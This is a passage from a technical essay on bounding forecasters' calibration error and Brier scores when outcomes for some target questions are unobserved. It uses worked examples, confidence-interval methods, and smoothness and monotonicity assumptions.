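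Adding up sharp bounds doesn't always produce a sharp bound. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, gives an example in which a third of the outcomes are missing and the observed ones are spread evenly between 0 and 3. The share of outcomes below any single threshold has a sharp bound. But a curve can satisfy all of these bounds and put only 1/9 of the population between 1 and 2, even though the observed outcomes alone put 2/9 there. Molinari uses the term *outer region* for a set that is sure to contain the truth but may also contain impossible values. The calibration bounds would also become an outer region if we learned something that links the bins, such as the overall rate of "yes" on the target, and didn't use it.

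The lower edge $a_k$ also gives a one-sided guarantee on its own. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives it for yes-or-no facts a researcher infers from a language model's output. If the fact is true in at least a share $\rho$ of the cases the researcher marks as confident positives, then the share of all cases in which it is true is at least $\rho$ times the share marked as confident positives. The bound is sharp because the fact could be false in all the other cases.

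### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster uses three forecasts, 5%, 40% and 90%, and the evaluator has the following figures.

| Bin | Share of target | Forecast $v$ | Unsupported share $\lambda$ | Supported frequency $m$ | Possible target frequency | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.52 | 0 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.09 to 0.89 | 0 | 0.49 |
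| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

For bin A, the lower edge is $0.5\times0.04=0.02$ and the upper edge is $0.02+0.5=0.52$. The forecast of 0.05 lies between them, so the gap could be anywhere from zero to 0.47.

On the supported questions the forecaster looks very good. The gaps there are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.05, and weighting them by each bin's share of the target gives

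$$0.6\times0.01+0.3\times0.05+0.1\times0.05=0.026 .$$

(Weighting each bin by its supported questions only gives 0.023.) For the whole target, the smallest possible error is $0.1\times0.02=0.002$, and the largest is

$$0.6\times0.47+0.3\times0.49+0.1\times0.22=0.451 .$$

The identified set is therefore $[0.002,\,0.451]$. The error reaches 0.451 if the answer is "yes" to every unsupported question in bins A and B and "no" to every one in bin C. It falls to 0.002 if the answer is "yes" to 6% of the unsupported questions in A, about 39% of those in B and all of those in C. The data don't make the middle of the interval more likely than its ends, so the midpoint, 0.23, would be a poor summary.

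The lower bound is tiny but not zero, so the forecaster cannot be perfectly calibrated. Even if every unsupported question in bin C came out "yes", the frequency there would be 0.88, and the forecaster said 0.90.

Resolving new kinds of questions would lower the upper bound by an amount that depends on their bin. Suppose one percentage point of the target moves from unsupported to supported, and the newly supported questions resolve "yes" as often as the supported questions already in their bin. The upper bound falls by 0.0096 if they are in bin A, 0.0085 if they are in C, and 0.0055 if they are in B. In both A and B, the worst case is that every unsupported question resolves "yes". Nearly all of the new answers in A are "no", which rules out a lot of possible error, but almost half of those in B are "yes", as in the worst case, so the bound falls less.

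### What it takes to certify a forecaster

The two edges of a bin's interval are $\lambda_k$ apart, so the forecast is at least $\lambda_k/2$ from one of them. Summed over the bins, this makes the upper bound on calibration error at least $\lambda/2$. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is $0.6\times0.5+0.3\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.56$, so no forecaster with those unsupported shares could have an upper bound below 0.28, however good its record.

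If no target question is supported, $\lambda=1$ and worlds A and B give the two ends of the identified set, which are zero and the average of $\max(v,1-v)$. The upper end is at least one half for every forecaster. It equals one half only for a forecaster who says 50% to everything, and it is 0.99 for one who says 1% to everything. Choosing the forecaster with the lowest upper bound would therefore reward staying close to 50%.

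Low forecasts are the ones a safety case would rely on, and they need nearly complete support. In a bin with a forecast of 0.01 and a supported frequency of 0.01, the upper edge is $0.01+0.99\lambda$, so the largest gap is $0.99\lambda$, which stays under 0.05 only if $\lambda$ is below about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that $\lambda$ is that small requires sampling at least 59 target questions at random and finding every one supported (since $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$). This calculation takes as given the rule for what counts as supported.

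An error tolerance of 0.05 is also generous for a forecast of 1%, because it allows harm in 6% of cases. To keep harm to at most 2% of cases, $\lambda$ must be below about 1%, which requires a sample of at least 299 questions, all of them supported. The bound does not determine how much weight a decision should give to the worst case.

Showing that a forecaster is badly calibrated takes far less support. Suppose the forecast is again 1%, but harm followed in 20% of the supported cases. If half the bin is unsupported, the frequency of harm across the whole bin is still at least 10%. The forecast stays outside the interval until the unsupported share $\lambda$ reaches 95%. The bound can therefore show that a forecaster is overoptimistic even when most of the target is unsupported, although it could never show that a good forecaster is well calibrated on the same target.

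### Why the signed gap and the Brier score are simpler

The *signed gap*, the average forecast minus the overall frequency of "yes", is easier to bound than calibration error because it has no absolute value. It is linear in $\mu$, so its extremes always occur when the unsupported answers are all "yes" or all "no". In the worked example, the average forecast is 0.24 and the overall frequency lies between 0.107 and 0.667, so the signed gap lies between −0.427 and 0.133. The width of this interval is $\lambda = 0.56$, regardless of how the unsupported questions are distributed across bins. However, errors in opposite directions cancel, so a signed gap of zero doesn't imply good calibration.

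The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the answer, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and the score rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones as well as calibration. Since $Y^2=Y$ when $Y$ is 0 or 1, the average score in a bin is

$$E_T\big[(v_k-Y)^2\mid B_k\big]=v_k^2+(1-2v_k)\,f_k ,$$

which is again linear in the unknown frequency. One only has to insert $a_k$ and $b_k$. The three bins give 0.021 to 0.471, 0.178 to 0.338 and 0.106 to 0.266, and the whole target gives 0.076 to 0.410. A forecaster who says 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25, so these data don't show whether the forecaster in the example does better than that.

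The bound on the difference between two forecasters' scores can be much tighter than the bound on either score, because where the forecasts nearly agree, an unknown answer changes both scores by about the same amount. On a single question, the difference between the Brier scores of forecasts $p$ and $q$ is $p^2-q^2-2(p-q)Y$, so an unknown answer can change it by at most $2|p-q|$. Suppose half of a bin is unsupported and two forecasters give those questions 5% and 8%. The bound on each forecaster's own score is more than 0.4 wide, but the unsupported questions add only 0.03 to the width of the bound on the difference.

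In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) bound such measures with one general formula. They study cases like credit scoring, where a bank learns whether an applicant would default only if the applicant gets the loan. Any measure of the form $E[\beta_0(X)+\beta_1(X)Y]$, with known functions $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, has bounds that are simple averages. The Brier score has this form. So does what they call calibration, which is the frequency of "yes" in a forecast bin, not the absolute gap between that frequency and the forecast. The true positive rate doesn't, because the unknown answers appear in both its numerator and its denominator. Their framework includes the bounds without assumptions as a special case, although they also assume overlap, which means that every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan.

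### Sampling error and confidence intervals

So far we have treated the supported frequencies as exact, but in practice they are estimates, so the edges of the interval have sampling error. In bin A, this error can be small compared with the width of the identified set. Suppose the evaluator has the complete list of target questions, so that $\lambda=0.5$ is known, and estimates $m=0.04$ from 400 equally weighted resolved questions. The standard error of $m$ is about 0.0098, and the standard error of each edge is half that, 0.0049. A 95% confidence interval for the target frequency then runs from 0.012 to 0.528, a width of 0.516. With 40,000 resolved questions, it would run from 0.019 to 0.521, which is only 0.014 narrower.

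Those intervals use a multiplier of 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96 because they are meant to cover the one true value rather than the whole identified set, a distinction Imbens and Manski (2004) draw in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*. If the set is wide, the true value can be close to at most one edge, and only an error at that edge can exclude it, so each side can have the full 5% chance of error. For bin A, the interval with 1.645 covers the true frequency at least 95% of the time and the whole identified set about 90% of the time. Covering the whole set 95% of the time takes 1.96, which gives 0.010 to 0.530. The two kinds of coverage are easy to confuse. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025), for example, reproduces the formula for covering the true value but describes the result as an interval that covers the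 set.

The shortcut fails when the identified set is very narrow. The true value is then close to both edges, errors on either side can exclude it, and coverage falls towards 90%. The interval would even be shorter with a few answers missing than with none missing, which makes no sense. Imbens and Manski fix this by letting the multiplier $z$ depend on the estimated width. With standard errors $s_a$ and $s_b$ for the two edges, the interval is $[\hat a-z s_a,\;\hat b+z s_b]$, where $z$ solves

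$$\Phi\!\left(z+\frac{\hat b-\hat a}{\max(s_a,s_b)}\right)-\Phi(-z)=0.95$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The solution is 1.96 when the width is zero, about 1.68 when it equals one standard error, and about 1.65 when it equals two. In bin A the width is roughly 100 standard errors, so the adjustment makes no visible difference there.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the proof tacitly assumes the estimated width becomes unusually precise as the true width approaches zero, a property called superefficiency. The estimated width for a mean with missing answers has this property, because if no answers are missing in the population, none are missing in the sample and the estimated width is exactly zero. The same holds for a bin's frequency if the evaluator finds $\lambda_k$ by counting questions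 under a fixed rule. The property can fail when the two edges come from separate estimates, as they may once one adds assumptions such as smoothness. The estimated lower edge can then land above the upper one.

For that case, Stoye proposes an interval that accounts for the correlation between the two estimates and treats a very small estimated width as zero when choosing the multipliers. If the edges cross by too much, the interval is empty, which is a warning that the assumptions contradict the data. An empty interval is awkward to report, though, and *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) offers an alternative. In most cases, it amounts to a 90% interval for the identified set combined with a 95% interval for a single value that remains well defined even when the edges cross.

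These formulas should not be applied directly to the bounds on calibration error, because they assume that the estimated edges are approximately normal. An absolute gap can't be negative, so sampling noise around a true gap of zero can only push the estimate up. With 100 resolved questions in the 50% bin of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the estimated gap averages about 0.04. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) reports this bias in simulations with known calibration, and finds it worse for better-calibrated models. The estimated lower bound $d_k^-$ is also biased upward when the forecast is near an edge.

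A cruder method avoids the problem. It computes a confidence interval for each bin's supported frequency, wide enough that all the intervals simultaneously contain the true frequencies with 95% probability, and inserts the least favourable values into the formulas for $d_k^-$ and $d_k^+$. With three bins, splitting the 5% equally gives a multiplier of about 2.39. If each bin in the worked example has 400 resolved questions and the unsupported shares are known, the interval for the calibration error runs from 0 to 0.465, compared with an identified set of 0.002 to 0.451. The upper end hardly changes, but the evidence against perfect calibration disappears because the supported frequency in bin C could now be as high as 0.89, which puts that bin's upper bound above 0.90. Recovering that evidence would take about 1,200 resolved questions in bin C.

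## Bounds from smoothness

World B is possible only if the frequency of "yes" can jump from 3% to 100% between two questions that may differ very little. Someone who doubts that such jumps happen can assume they don't and get a tighter bound.

The *Lipschitz assumption* limits how fast $\mu$ can change. It needs a distance $d(x,x')$ between questions and a constant $L$, and it requires that for every pair of questions

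$$|\mu(x)-\mu(x')|\le L\,d(x,x').$$

With $L=0.1$, the frequencies of two kinds of question one unit apart differ by at most ten percentage points. The assumption restricts only frequencies, so two nearly identical questions can still resolve differently. We take the distance and $L$ as given for now, although choosing them is the hard part in practice.

### The upper and lower envelopes

Take an off-support question $x$ and a supported question $x'$. The assumption puts $\mu(x)$ between $\mu(x')-L\,d(x,x')$ and $\mu(x')+L\,d(x,x')$. This holds for every supported $x'$ at once, and a frequency can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so $\mu(x)$ lies between

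$$\mu^-(x)=\max\Big\{0,\;\sup_{x'\notin Z}\big[\mu(x')-L\,d(x,x')\big]\Big\}$$

and

$$\mu^+(x)=\min\Big\{1,\;\inf_{x'\notin Z}\big[\mu(x')+L\,d(x,x')\big]\Big\},$$

where $x'$ ranges over the support of $S$. These two functions are the lower and upper *envelopes*.

A farther supported question can set a tighter upper or lower limit than the nearest one. Let $L=0.2$, and suppose an off-support question lies at distance 1 from a kind of question that comes true 10% of the time and, in the opposite direction, at distance 2 from a kind that comes true 50% of the time. The nearer kind allows frequencies from 0 to 30%, and the farther kind allows 10% to 90%. Together they limit the frequency to between 10% and 30%, and the lower limit comes from the farther kind.

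The envelopes are sharp. When $x$ moves by one unit, each expression $\mu(x')-L\,d(x,x')$ changes by at most $L$, so the largest of them also changes by at most $L$. Since $\mu^-$ also equals $\mu$ on the support, it is a possible $\mu$, with every off-support frequency as low as it can be. The same argument works for $\mu^+$.

In the example of 1,000 AI deployments, suppose each of the 400 unsupported deployments lies at distance $d$ from supported deployments that lead to harm 3% of the time, and that no other supported deployment gives a tighter limit. If $L d=0.1$, the unsupported deployments lead to harm at most 13% of the time, and the upper bound on calibration error falls from 0.388 to $0.4\times0.10=0.04$. World B remains possible only if $L d$ is at least 0.97.

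### The linear program and its closed form

Khan and colleagues worked out bounds of this type for evaluating new decision rules. In forecasting terms, their method bounds how much the unsupported questions contribute to the overall rate of "yes". Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the questions on the evaluator's list, both resolved and target, let $N$ be the number of target questions, and let $\hat\mu$ be an estimate of $\mu$ fitted to the resolved ones. The lower bound solves

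$$\min_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\ \frac1N\sum_{i:\,x_i\in Z}t_i$$

subject to

$$|t_i-t_j|\le L\,d(x_i,x_j)\ \text{ for all } i,j,\qquad t_i=\hat\mu(x_i)\ \text{ if } x_i\notin Z,\qquad 0\le t_i\le1 .$$

Each $t_i$ is a candidate value for the frequency at $x_i$. The objective and the constraints are linear, so this is a *linear program*. Maximizing the objective instead of minimizing it gives the upper bound.

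The program has a constraint for every pair of questions, or about 50 million constraints for 10,000 questions. Khan and colleagues put the worst-case running time of a general solver at order $n^5$. But they prove that nobody needs the solver, because the answer is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i:\,x_i\in Z}\max\Big\{0,\;\max_{j:\,x_j\notin Z}\big[\hat\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big\},$$

which is the estimated lower envelope, summed over the unsupported questions and divided by $N$. Computing it takes on the order of $n^2$ steps.

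This is because unsupported questions put no useful limits on each other. Let $x_1$ be supported and $x_2$ and $x_3$ unsupported. The direct limit on $t_3$ is $\hat\mu(x_1)-L\,d(x_1,x_3)$. The limit through $x_2$ is at best $\hat\mu(x_1)-L\,d(x_1,x_2)-L\,d(x_2,x_3)$. It is never tighter than the direct limit, because $d(x_1,x_2)+d(x_2,x_3)\ge d(x_1,x_3)$ by the triangle inequality. Khan and colleagues call this the *no-interaction property*.

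They add that the property fails under Hölder continuity, which replaces $L\,d(x,x')$ with $L\,d(x,x')^{\alpha}$. This looks like a mistake for exponents $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the usual range, because $d^{\alpha}$ then also satisfies the triangle inequality and their theorem applies with $d^{\alpha}$ as the distance. The property does fail when one assumes both smoothness and monotonicity (that $\mu$ never falls as some feature rises), and then one has to solve the program numerically.

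The program also has no solution if $\hat\mu$ changes faster than $L$ allows between two supported questions. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend smooth methods such as splines for fitting $\hat\mu$, since decision trees produce jumps.

In *Bellman–Whitney Envelopes*, Saravanan and Salla extend the bounds to a series of decisions, where each decision affects the situation for the next. With a single decision, their bounds reduce to the interval described here. Saravanan and Salla also sort actions into certifiably good, certifiably bad and ambiguous given the data.

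### How many resolved questions the bound needs

Even with unlimited data the envelopes stay some distance apart. With limited data there is also error in estimating where they are, and this error shrinks slowly. To estimate $\mu$ at a point, we average the answers of resolved questions within some radius $h$. Their frequencies can differ from the one we want by up to $L h$. With $J$ continuous features, the number of questions within the radius is proportional to $n h^J$, so the variance of the average is proportional to $1/(n h^J)$. A larger radius reduces the variance but increases the possible bias. The two contributions to the squared error balance when $h^2$ is of order $1/(n h^J)$, which gives $h$ of order $n^{-1/(J+2)}$ and a mean squared error of order

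$$n^{-2/(J+2)} .$$

Khan and colleagues prove that their estimated bound achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor, and that no estimator can beat the rate for every $\mu$ that satisfies the Lipschitz assumption. By comparison, the mean squared error of the bound without assumptions falls like $1/n$, because that bound requires only an average over the supported region.

The table ignores constants and logarithms. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

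| Continuous features $J$ | Typical error with $n=10{,}000$ | Factor by which $n$ must grow to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothness assumption | 0.01 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 128 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.66 | about 4.2 million |

This guarantee is useless for text embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. But it covers the worst-case $\mu$, and estimation is easier if the frequency depends on only two or three features. It is also easier if each feature takes only a few values, because one can then count the answers for each combination of values.

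More dimensions also widen the envelopes. In the earlier example with 400 yes-or-no features, the nearest resolved question was about 92% as far away as the average one. If no resolved question is close, each constrains the frequency only loosely, and the envelopes return to 0 and 1 unless $L$ is very small.

### From an average to calibration error

Khan and colleagues bound an average outcome and don't treat calibration error, so the following derivation uses their constraints but isn't their result. It assumes the estimated frequencies $\hat\mu$ are exact.

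Number the target questions $x_1,\dots,x_N$. For candidate frequencies $t=(t_1,\dots,t_N)$, the signed gap that bin $B_k$ contributes is

$$D_k(t)=\frac1N\sum_{i:\,x_i\in B_k}(v_k-t_i),$$

and the calibration error is $\sum_k|D_k(t)|$. Let $\mathcal T_L$ be the set of candidates that satisfy the constraints of the linear program. We want the largest and smallest values of $\sum_k|D_k(t)|$ over $\mathcal T_L$.

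The absolute value of a number is the larger of the number and its negative. The largest calibration error is therefore

$$\max_{s\in\{-1,1\}^K}\ \max_{t\in\mathcal T_L}\ \sum_{k=1}^K s_k\,D_k(t).$$

Each *sign pattern* $s$ assigns every bin $s_k=1$ if the forecast is too high or $s_k=-1$ if it is too low. For a fixed pattern, the inner maximum is a linear program, so three bins require eight programs and ten bins require 1,024. A forecaster who uses every whole percentage from 0 to 100 has 101 bins and about $2.5\times10^{30}$ patterns, too many to check one by one.

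We can compute the smallest calibration error with one linear program. We introduce a variable $g_k$ for each bin and minimize $\sum_k g_k$ subject to $g_k\ge D_k(t)$, $g_k\ge -D_k(t)$ and $t\in\mathcal T_L$. At the minimum, each $g_k$ equals $|D_k(t)|$. This doesn't work for the largest error because the constraints put no upper limit on $g_k$. As before, every value between the smallest and largest error is also possible, because any mixture of two candidates in $\mathcal T_L$ is also in $\mathcal T_L$.

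A shortcut is to bound each bin separately with the envelopes and add up the results, as we did without assumptions. The sum is always a valid bound, but it is no longer always sharp. It is sharp when the worst case has every forecast too low, because all the unsupported frequencies can equal the upper envelope at once. But if the worst case has forecasts too low in one bin and too high in another, the unsupported frequencies would have to equal the upper envelope in the first bin and the lower envelope in the second. The Lipschitz constraint can rule this out when questions in the two bins are close together.

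Suppose all the target questions are unsupported, and a forecaster gives 40% to half of them and 60% to the other half. Both groups lie at distance $0.3/L$ from resolved questions that come true half the time, so each group's frequency is between 0.2 and 0.8. If we bound each group separately, the gap between forecast and frequency can be as large as 0.4 in both, so the upper bound on calibration error is 0.4. But if the two groups are only $0.1/L$ apart, their frequencies can differ by at most 0.1. The calibration error is then largest when both frequencies equal 0.8 (or both equal 0.2), which gives gaps of 0.4 and 0.2 and a calibration error of 0.3.

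The Lipschitz assumption also raises the lower bound, which is zero when the bins are bounded separately. Both gaps could be zero only if the frequencies were 0.4 and 0.6, which are farther apart than the assumption allows, so the calibration error is at least 0.05. A forecaster who gives different probabilities to nearly identical questions can't be calibrated on both, and the assumption lets us establish this before any of the questions resolve.

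Most of the sign patterns can often be avoided. If a bin's forecast lies outside its range of possible frequencies, its sign is fixed. If unsupported questions in different bins are at least $1/L$ apart, the Lipschitz constraint between them has no effect, and adding up the separate bounds gives the exact answer. When many bins remain, the sum is still a conservative bound.

### The running example with a smoothness limit

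The forecaster in the earlier example gives forecasts of 5%, 40% and 90%. Suppose the supported questions in each bin all have the frequency given earlier (0.04, 0.45 and 0.85). Suppose also that every unsupported question is at distance $d$ from a supported question in its own bin, and that questions in different bins are at least $1/L$ apart. Then the unsupported frequency in each bin is within $L d$ of the supported one, and between 0 and 1.

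With $L d=0.1$, the unsupported frequency in bin A is at most 0.14, so the bin's overall frequency is at most $0.5\times0.04+0.5\times0.14=0.09$. The forecast is 0.05, so the largest gap is 0.04. The same calculation gives 0.13 for bin B and 0.07 for bin C, and the upper bound is

$$0.6\times0.04+0.3\times0.13+0.1\times0.07=0.070 .$$

| $L d$ | Frequency in A | Frequency in B | Frequency in C | Lower bound | Upper bound |
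|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.37 to 0.53 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.003 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 0.21 to 0.69 | 0.79 to 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.02 to 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.451 |

At $L d=0$ the unsupported questions come true exactly as often as the supported ones, and the calibration error is a single number. At $L d=1$ smoothness excludes nothing and the earlier interval returns. (The upper bound in fact reaches 0.451 at $L d=0.96$.)

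Under smoothness, the upper bound can fall below the earlier floor of 0.28. Bringing it down to 0.05 for this forecaster requires $L d$ to be about 0.046 or less. Questions unlike any that have resolved must then come true at a rate within five percentage points of the rate for the nearest resolved questions. This is a strong assumption for a question about a new kind of AI system.

### Two experiments with known answers

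Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on data in which the missing outcomes were known. One dataset describes yeast proteins by eight measurements, each between 0 and 1, and assigns them to classes. Dropping six rare classes left 1,299 proteins in four classes. The rule being evaluated guessed a protein's class at random, using probabilities from a logistic regression. The records came from the same rule, except that it never made guesses with a probability below 5%, so some guesses had no records. They drew 10,000 samples of each of several sizes and checked how often the interval contained the rule's true accuracy, with a tolerance of 0.01.

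| $L$ | Program solvable, $n=1{,}000$ | Program solvable, $n=10{,}000$ | Coverage, $n=1{,}000$ | Coverage, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 0% | 40.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 10.6% | 59.7% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 64.6% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 70.6% | 98.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 99.2% |

With small $L$, the program stops having a solution as the sample grows, because the fitted $\hat\mu$ is steeper than $L$ allows. Khan and colleagues conclude that $\mu$ probably doesn't satisfy the assumption for $L=1$ or $L=2$. That may be right, but the test depends on the fitted model. For $L=2$, the share of solvable programs fell from 99.5% at $n=5{,}000$ to 10.6% at $n=10{,}000$, even though a sample of 5,000 already contains about 98% of the distinct proteins. The more likely cause of the drop is the regression software's default penalty on steep fits, which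 has a fixed size and so has less effect in larger samples.

With no limit on $L$, the assumptions hold by construction, but coverage is still well below 100% at $n=1{,}000$. The intervals allow for sampling error only up to the tolerance of 0.01, so they aren't confidence intervals.

Khan and colleagues take the good coverage at $L=4$ and $L=5$ as a sign that these values are plausible. This is weak evidence, because $L=5$ excludes very little. Two proteins that differ by 0.2 in a single measurement can then have frequencies of 0 and 1, so the frequency of one does not limit the frequency of the other. An interval nearly as wide as the one without assumptions will cover nearly as often, whether or not $\mu$ is smooth.

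They also compared their intervals with those from a 2021 method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which uses confidence limits for $\mu$ instead of fitted values. The older method's intervals were 43% to 58% wider. At $n=1{,}000$, the average widths were 0.0049 and 0.0031. Part of the extra width allows for estimation error, which the new intervals do not account for. The comparison also used $L=1$ after reducing every measurement to a yes-or-no feature. If distance was still Euclidean, any two different combinations of features were at least 1 apart, so smoothness alone put no useful limit on an outcome between 0 and 1. The comparison would then show the effect of treating estimation error differently, not the value of assuming smoothness.

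The other experiment is more informative. In May 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen news articles to visitors of its front page and recorded whether they clicked. Khan and colleagues used one hour of these data, with 16,628 visits and five numerical features per visitor. They simulated a policy that showed all articles to visitors above a cut-off of 0.5 on one feature and only the more promising articles to everyone else. They then bounded the click rate under a lower cut-off, which would show some visitors articles that the simulated policy never showed them. Because Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, they could compare the bounds with an estimate from the full data.

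| New cut-off | Share of visits without overlap | Reduction in width compared with no smoothness assumption ($L=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The fitted model alone overestimated the click rate, by more at lower cut-offs. The intervals also widened at lower cut-offs, because more visitors then fall outside the support and farther from it. For larger values of $L$, the intervals consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the randomized data.

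These reductions are large partly because clicks are rare. The bound without assumptions has to allow for every unseen visitor clicking, which is implausible when only a few percent of the others do. Forecasts of rare harms have the same structure, so smoothness could tighten their bounds a great deal too. But visitors just below a cut-off closely resemble those just above it, whereas forecasts about unprecedented events may have no such close neighbours.

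### Confidence intervals under smoothness

The estimated envelopes converge too slowly for the usual normal approximation, and Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, object that the earlier guarantees can degrade when $\hat\mu$ fits the supported region poorly. They propose intervals for treatment effects that hold in finite samples, building on David Donoho's method for worst-case estimation.

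The method estimates an unsupported average by a weighted average of observed answers. Answers from nearby questions can add less bias, but there may be few of them. Including answers from more distant questions reduces the variance but increases the largest bias that the Lipschitz assumption permits. The method uses the weights that give the shortest confidence interval. If the largest possible bias is $b$ and the standard error is $s$, the 95% interval extends $c(b/s)\,s$ to either side of the estimate, where $c(r)$ is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean $r$ and variance 1. With no bias, $c$ is the usual 1.96, and for large $r$ it is close to $r+1.645$.

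In bin A of the running example, 400 resolved questions give a standard error of about 0.0098. With $L d=0.1$, the interval for the unsupported frequency extends $0.1+1.645\times0.0098\approx0.116$ to either side of 0.04. The upper limit is 0.156, compared with 0.14 if we ignore sampling error.

Ma and colleagues use the worst-case method only where overlap is poor and ordinary confidence intervals elsewhere. They report that their intervals are much shorter than those from an earlier approach that applied the worst case everywhere, with similar coverage. Their theory assumes normally distributed noise with known variance. Yes-or-no answers satisfy this assumption only approximately, and only after averaging. The theory covers linear quantities, such as a bin's frequency, but not the absolute gap, so bounding calibration error again requires the cruder method of simultaneous intervals.

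### Bounds from higher derivatives

A Lipschitz bound with a single constant $L$ does not account for patterns in the data. If the frequency of "yes" has risen steadily with the time horizon, the bound still allows it to fall just as steeply beyond the longest horizon among the resolved questions. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) uses more of the observed shape. It assumes that $\mu$ has derivatives up to some order $q$, and that in each direction the $q$-th derivative stays everywhere within the range it covers on the support.

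The bounds then follow from Taylor's theorem. Let $x_0$ be a supported question, $r$ the distance from $x_0$ to $x$, and $\mu^{(\ell)}$ the $\ell$-th derivative in the direction from $x_0$ to $x$. Then

$$\mu(x)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{q-1}\mu^{(\ell)}(x_0)\,\frac{r^\ell}{\ell!}+\mu^{(q)}(\xi)\,\frac{r^q}{q!}$$

for some point $\xi$ between $x_0$ and $x$. Everything on the right comes from the support except $\mu^{(q)}(\xi)$. Replacing it with the smallest value of that derivative on the support gives a lower bound, and replacing it with the largest gives an upper bound. As with the envelopes, one does this for every supported $x_0$ and keeps the tightest result. On the support itself, the two bounds coincide with $\mu$.

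For $q=1$ the result resembles the Lipschitz bound, but the data supply the limits on the slope, with a separate limit for each direction and for rising and falling. Suppose the horizon $h$, in months, is the only feature, resolved questions have horizons of up to 12 months, and on this range

$$\mu(h)=0.02+0.005\,h+\frac{h^2}{2400}.$$

The frequency rises from 2% to 14%, and its slope rises from 0.005 to 0.015 per month. For questions with a horizon of 24 months, the assumptions give:

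| Assumption | Possible frequency at 24 months |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz, $L=0.015$ | 0 to 0.32 |
| Slope stays within its observed range ($q=1$) | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Second derivative stays within its observed range ($q=2$) | exactly 0.38 |

The last two rows contradict each other. The second derivative is constant on the support, so with $q=2$ the slope must keep increasing. It reaches 0.025 at 24 months, which $q=1$ forbids. Resolved questions fit both assumptions perfectly, so we can't use them to choose between the two. The $q=2$ assumption must eventually fail, since it would push the frequency above 1 after about 43 months.

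Pfister and Bühlmann describe the condition as uncheckable and argue that any guarantee for extrapolation has to rest on one like it. They interpret it as assuming that nothing unexpected happens to the derivatives outside the observed range. That is a sensible default for many scientific measurements. But for forecasts about advanced AI, some of the people who worry most expect the steepest changes to come after the range in which questions have resolved, and the assumption excludes that possibility.

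They prove that their estimated bounds converge to the true ones if the estimates of $\mu$ and its derivatives do. They combine random forests with local polynomial fits because derivatives are hard to estimate, especially with many features. In simulations with two and eight features and up to 1,600 observations, the estimated bounds approached the correct ones for random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Linear regression failed because it couldn't fit the curve.

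The width of the bounds also predicted error better than distance did. In simulations where half of the test points lay outside the support, ranking points by distance to the nearest observation kept errors low only for the supported half. Ranking them by the width of the bounds relative to the noise in the data kept errors low for about three quarters of the points. The simulated function depended on only one feature, so a point could be far from all the data and still be easy to predict.

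Pfister and Bühlmann tested their bounds on real data by predicting the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown, and the age of abalone (a shellfish) from body measurements. They built intervals meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. When they held out random eighths of the data, the intervals from four standard methods came close to 80%. When they held out a whole range of crown areas or shell lengths, the standard intervals fell below 80% in some ranges. Versions of these methods with extrapolation bounds avoided the shortfall, but their intervals were often wider than necessary.

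Tree crowns and shell lengths vary continuously, but the method accepts categorical features only if every category in the target also occurs in the data. A forecasting question on a new topic violates this condition, and a slope can't be estimated for a feature that has the same value in every resolved question. The Lipschitz bound still applies if someone specifies how far the new topic is from the old ones.

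## Bounds from order and from logical links to resolvable questions

A smoothness bound needs a distance between questions, and any distance is hard to defend for a new kind of question. An order is often easier to defend. For example, we may not know how far a five-year question is from a ten-year one, but an event that happens within five years also happens within ten.

### Monotonicity

Write $x\preceq x'$ if $x$ comes before $x'$ in some known order. *Monotonicity* is the assumption that $\mu(x)\le\mu(x')$ whenever $x\preceq x'$. For an unsupported question $x$, it gives

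$$\sup_{x'\notin Z,\;x'\preceq x}\mu(x')\;\le\;\mu(x)\;\le\;\inf_{x'\notin Z,\;x\preceq x'}\mu(x').$$

If no supported question comes before $x$, the lower limit is 0, and if none comes after it, the upper limit is 1. The bounds are sharp because each limit, as a function of $x$, never decreases along the order and agrees with $\mu$ on the support.

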